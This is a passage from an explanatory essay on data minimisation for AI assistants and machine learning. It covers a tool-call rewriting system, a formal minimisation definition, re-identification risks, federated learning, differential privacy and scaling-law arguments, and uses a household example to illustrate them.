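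ToolMinimize checks each call before it leaves and rewrites it in one of four ways. It can remove an optional field, make a value more general, substitute an invented but valid value, or shorten a value, for example by rounding map coordinates. To measure the improvement, Li and Xu give each private item a cost and add up the costs:

cost of an item = sensitivity × exposure × necessity

Each item's score is the product of its sensitivity, its exposure and a third factor, which is 0 if the tool needs the item and 1 if it doesn't. Sensitivity runs from 1 to 4. Exposure runs from 0.2 for a program on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company with no data protection contract. Suppose a user asks about the weather near her cancer hospital, and the assistant sends the weather service the hospital's name, street address and postcode. Their sensitivities are 4, 3 and 3, so the call's total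 score is (4 × 1 × 1) + (3 × 1 × 1) + (3 × 1 × 1) = 10. ToolMinimize changes the location to "New York, NY", which the service does need, and the score falls to zero.

Across 307 calls from the three models, rewriting reduced the total cost by 81.2% to 92.0%, depending on the model. These percentages cover only the items that the software detected. The basic version caught 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, and adding a language tool raised this to 73.9%.

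Rewriting can also remove too much. When Li and Xu ran 20 tasks from start to finish, 16 still gave an equivalent result. The other four were map tasks, which failed because the software had deleted the destination address. If Nell needs directions to her counsellor, the assistant has to send the map service the counsellor's address, but it could still leave out why she is going.

### A mathematical definition

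Data minimisation is easier to test if engineers can state it as a calculation. Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, define it for the data used to train a model: remove as many entries as possible while the model's average error rises by no more than a set amount. In symbols:

Choose B to minimise ‖B‖₁, subject to J(θ̂; X, Y) − J(θ*; X, Y) ≤ α

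Here θ̂ is the value of θ that minimises (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ ⊙ Bᵢ), yᵢ), with the sum running over all n records.

Suppose Ruth and Owen want a system that detects whether Nell is home by four o'clock. They collect four readings on each of 100 afternoons: whether the front door opened, whether anything moved in the kitchen, how loud the house was, and whether a camera recognised Nell's face.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
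|---|---|---|
| n and p | Number of records, and of entries in each record | 100 afternoons and 4 readings |
| X and Y | All the records, and the correct answers | The readings, and whether Nell was home |
| xᵢ and yᵢ | Record number i and its correct answer | One afternoon |
| B | A table the same size as X, with 1 for each entry kept and ⊥ for each one removed | 100 rows and 4 columns |
| Bᵢ | Row i of B | The choices for one afternoon |
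| xᵢ ⊙ Bᵢ | Record i after removing the entries marked ⊥ | What remains of that afternoon |
| ‖B‖₁ | The number of 1s in B | Entries kept, at most 400 |
| f_θ | The model, with adjustable parameters θ | Software that predicts "home" or "not home" |
| ℓ | The loss, or penalty, for one prediction | 0 if right, 1 if wrong |
| J | The average loss on the complete records | The share of wrong predictions |
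| θ* and θ̂ | Parameters learned from the complete data and from the reduced data | Two versions of the software |
| α | The largest acceptable rise in J | The family's choice |

They then compare three choices of B. The error counts are invented.

| Readings kept | ‖B‖₁ | Wrong predictions | J | Rise in J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 400 | 4 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Door and kitchen movement | 200 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
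| Door only | 100 | 9 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

If the family sets α at 0.02, the best of these choices is to keep the door and movement readings. If it accepts a rise of 0.05, the door readings are enough. It doesn't need the camera in either case. B can also remove single entries, so an algorithm might keep the movement readings from only some afternoons.

The definition makes "necessary" precise, but someone still has to choose α. A company that sets it at zero can justify keeping any data that improve its model even slightly, much as a company can justify more collection by naming a broader purpose. The formula also treats every entry equally, so a door reading counts as much as a recognised face. Finally, an algorithm needs the complete data to solve the problem, so the method reduces what a company keeps but not what it first collects.

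### Smaller datasets can still identify people

Ganesh and colleagues found that models often need only a small part of their training data. On records of 11,162 bank customers, one algorithm lost 2% in accuracy when it kept 18.75% of the entries, and 5% when it kept 6.25%.

But privacy did not improve to the same extent. The researchers tested re-identification, in which an attacker tries to match a known person to a record in the reduced data. For most algorithms, the attack on a collection of handwritten digits still succeeded almost every time after the algorithm had removed about 80% of the data. The attacker in this test already had the complete original records. A stranger is unlikely to know that much, but somebody who lives in the house comes close. Owen would need only a few remaining entries to work out which were about Ruth.

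In a reconstruction attack, the attacker infers missing entries from statistical relationships in the remaining data. This risk also stayed significant even in the smallest datasets. If the family deletes "Nell out, Thursday 4 to 5" from its log but keeps the times when the front door opened, an attacker can still work out most of that entry.

The risk of re-identification depends more on which data the algorithm removes than on how much. Removing whole records at random reduced the risk roughly in line with the size of the dataset, because people whose records were removed could no longer be found in it. Removing the same columns from everyone did much less, since the remaining columns could still single people out. Adjusting the algorithm to favour removing the most distinctive columns cut the risk for the digits by more than half with no further loss of accuracy.

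### Federated learning and differential privacy

Companies often mention two other techniques when describing how they protect training data. In *SoK*, a survey of data minimisation in machine learning, Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) classify each technique by who could see the data at each stage.

In federated learning, the family's own device trains a copy of the model on the family's data and sends the company only the resulting changes to the model. Differential privacy adds carefully measured randomness, so that the result of a calculation barely depends on any one record. Formally, a procedure A has this property if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible results O:

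Pr[A(X) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(X′) ∈ O] + δ

Pr means probability. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, including one record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. But if each clip counts as one record, a family with thousands of clips gets much weaker protection than a single clip does.

| Technique | What the company receives | What it mainly protects against | Main weakness |
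|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Changes to the model | The company inspecting the original data | A curious company can sometimes extract training examples from the changes |
| Central differential privacy | All the original data | Someone learning about a record from the finished model | No protection from the company or from a breach of its servers |
| Local differential privacy | Data to which the family's device has already added noise | The company, and anyone who gets the data later | The model usually becomes much less accurate |

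Central differential privacy can work against minimisation, because a model trained this way needs more data to reach the same accuracy. A company could truthfully advertise differential privacy while collecting more recordings from homes than before. Federated learning fits minimisation better, and companies can add differential privacy to reduce what the model updates reveal. Neither technique limits what Owen can see on his own device.

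### What minimisation might cost

Some critics think that collecting less data means giving up useful discoveries. *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues, 2022) quotes a 2018 warning by Mark MacCarthy that following the principle of data minimisation "would sacrifice considerable social benefit". For example, a gradual change in how somebody moves around the kitchen might turn out to be an early sign of dementia, but researchers couldn't look for it in past recordings if every family had deleted theirs after a week.

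One reply is that extra data brings diminishing returns, for which Biega and Finck cite evidence. Shanmugam and colleagues used this idea to build software that estimates how a model's performance changes as data accumulate, and stops collection when the predicted improvement from the next batch is too small. On a set of business ratings, it stopped after 42% of the available data. A program given the full performance curve in advance would have stopped at 41%, and one using a more common way of estimating the curve would have stopped at 61%.

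This is good evidence against collecting data indefinitely for a purpose that a company can already measure. But the tests used ratings of films and businesses, so they don't show where the curve flattens for household recordings. The company also chooses the stopping threshold, and Shanmugam and colleagues warn that a company acting in bad faith could pick a type of model that needs a lot of personal data. Above all, a company can't draw such a curve for a discovery that nobody has thought of yet.

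Researchers hoping for unexpected discoveries can recruit volunteers, as they did for BabyView. They could search for signs of dementia in an archive of footage from older people's kitchens, with similar limits on access, without a company keeping footage from every customer. Volunteers may differ from other families, so researchers would have to seek out homes usually missing from such studies.

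The adequacy requirement allows for that effort, but it doesn't justify collecting more from everyone. Shanmugam and colleagues found that for about 20% of users, predictions became less accurate as the system collected more data. Indiscriminate collection is therefore a poor way to help the people a system serves badly.

The case for large-scale recording is strongest for rare emergencies. A few hundred volunteer families might never record a baby who stops breathing, whereas a company with a million cameras might record several. Even then, the company could keep only a few minutes around each suspected emergency, ask the parents for permission to use them, and delete the rest of the night's footage.
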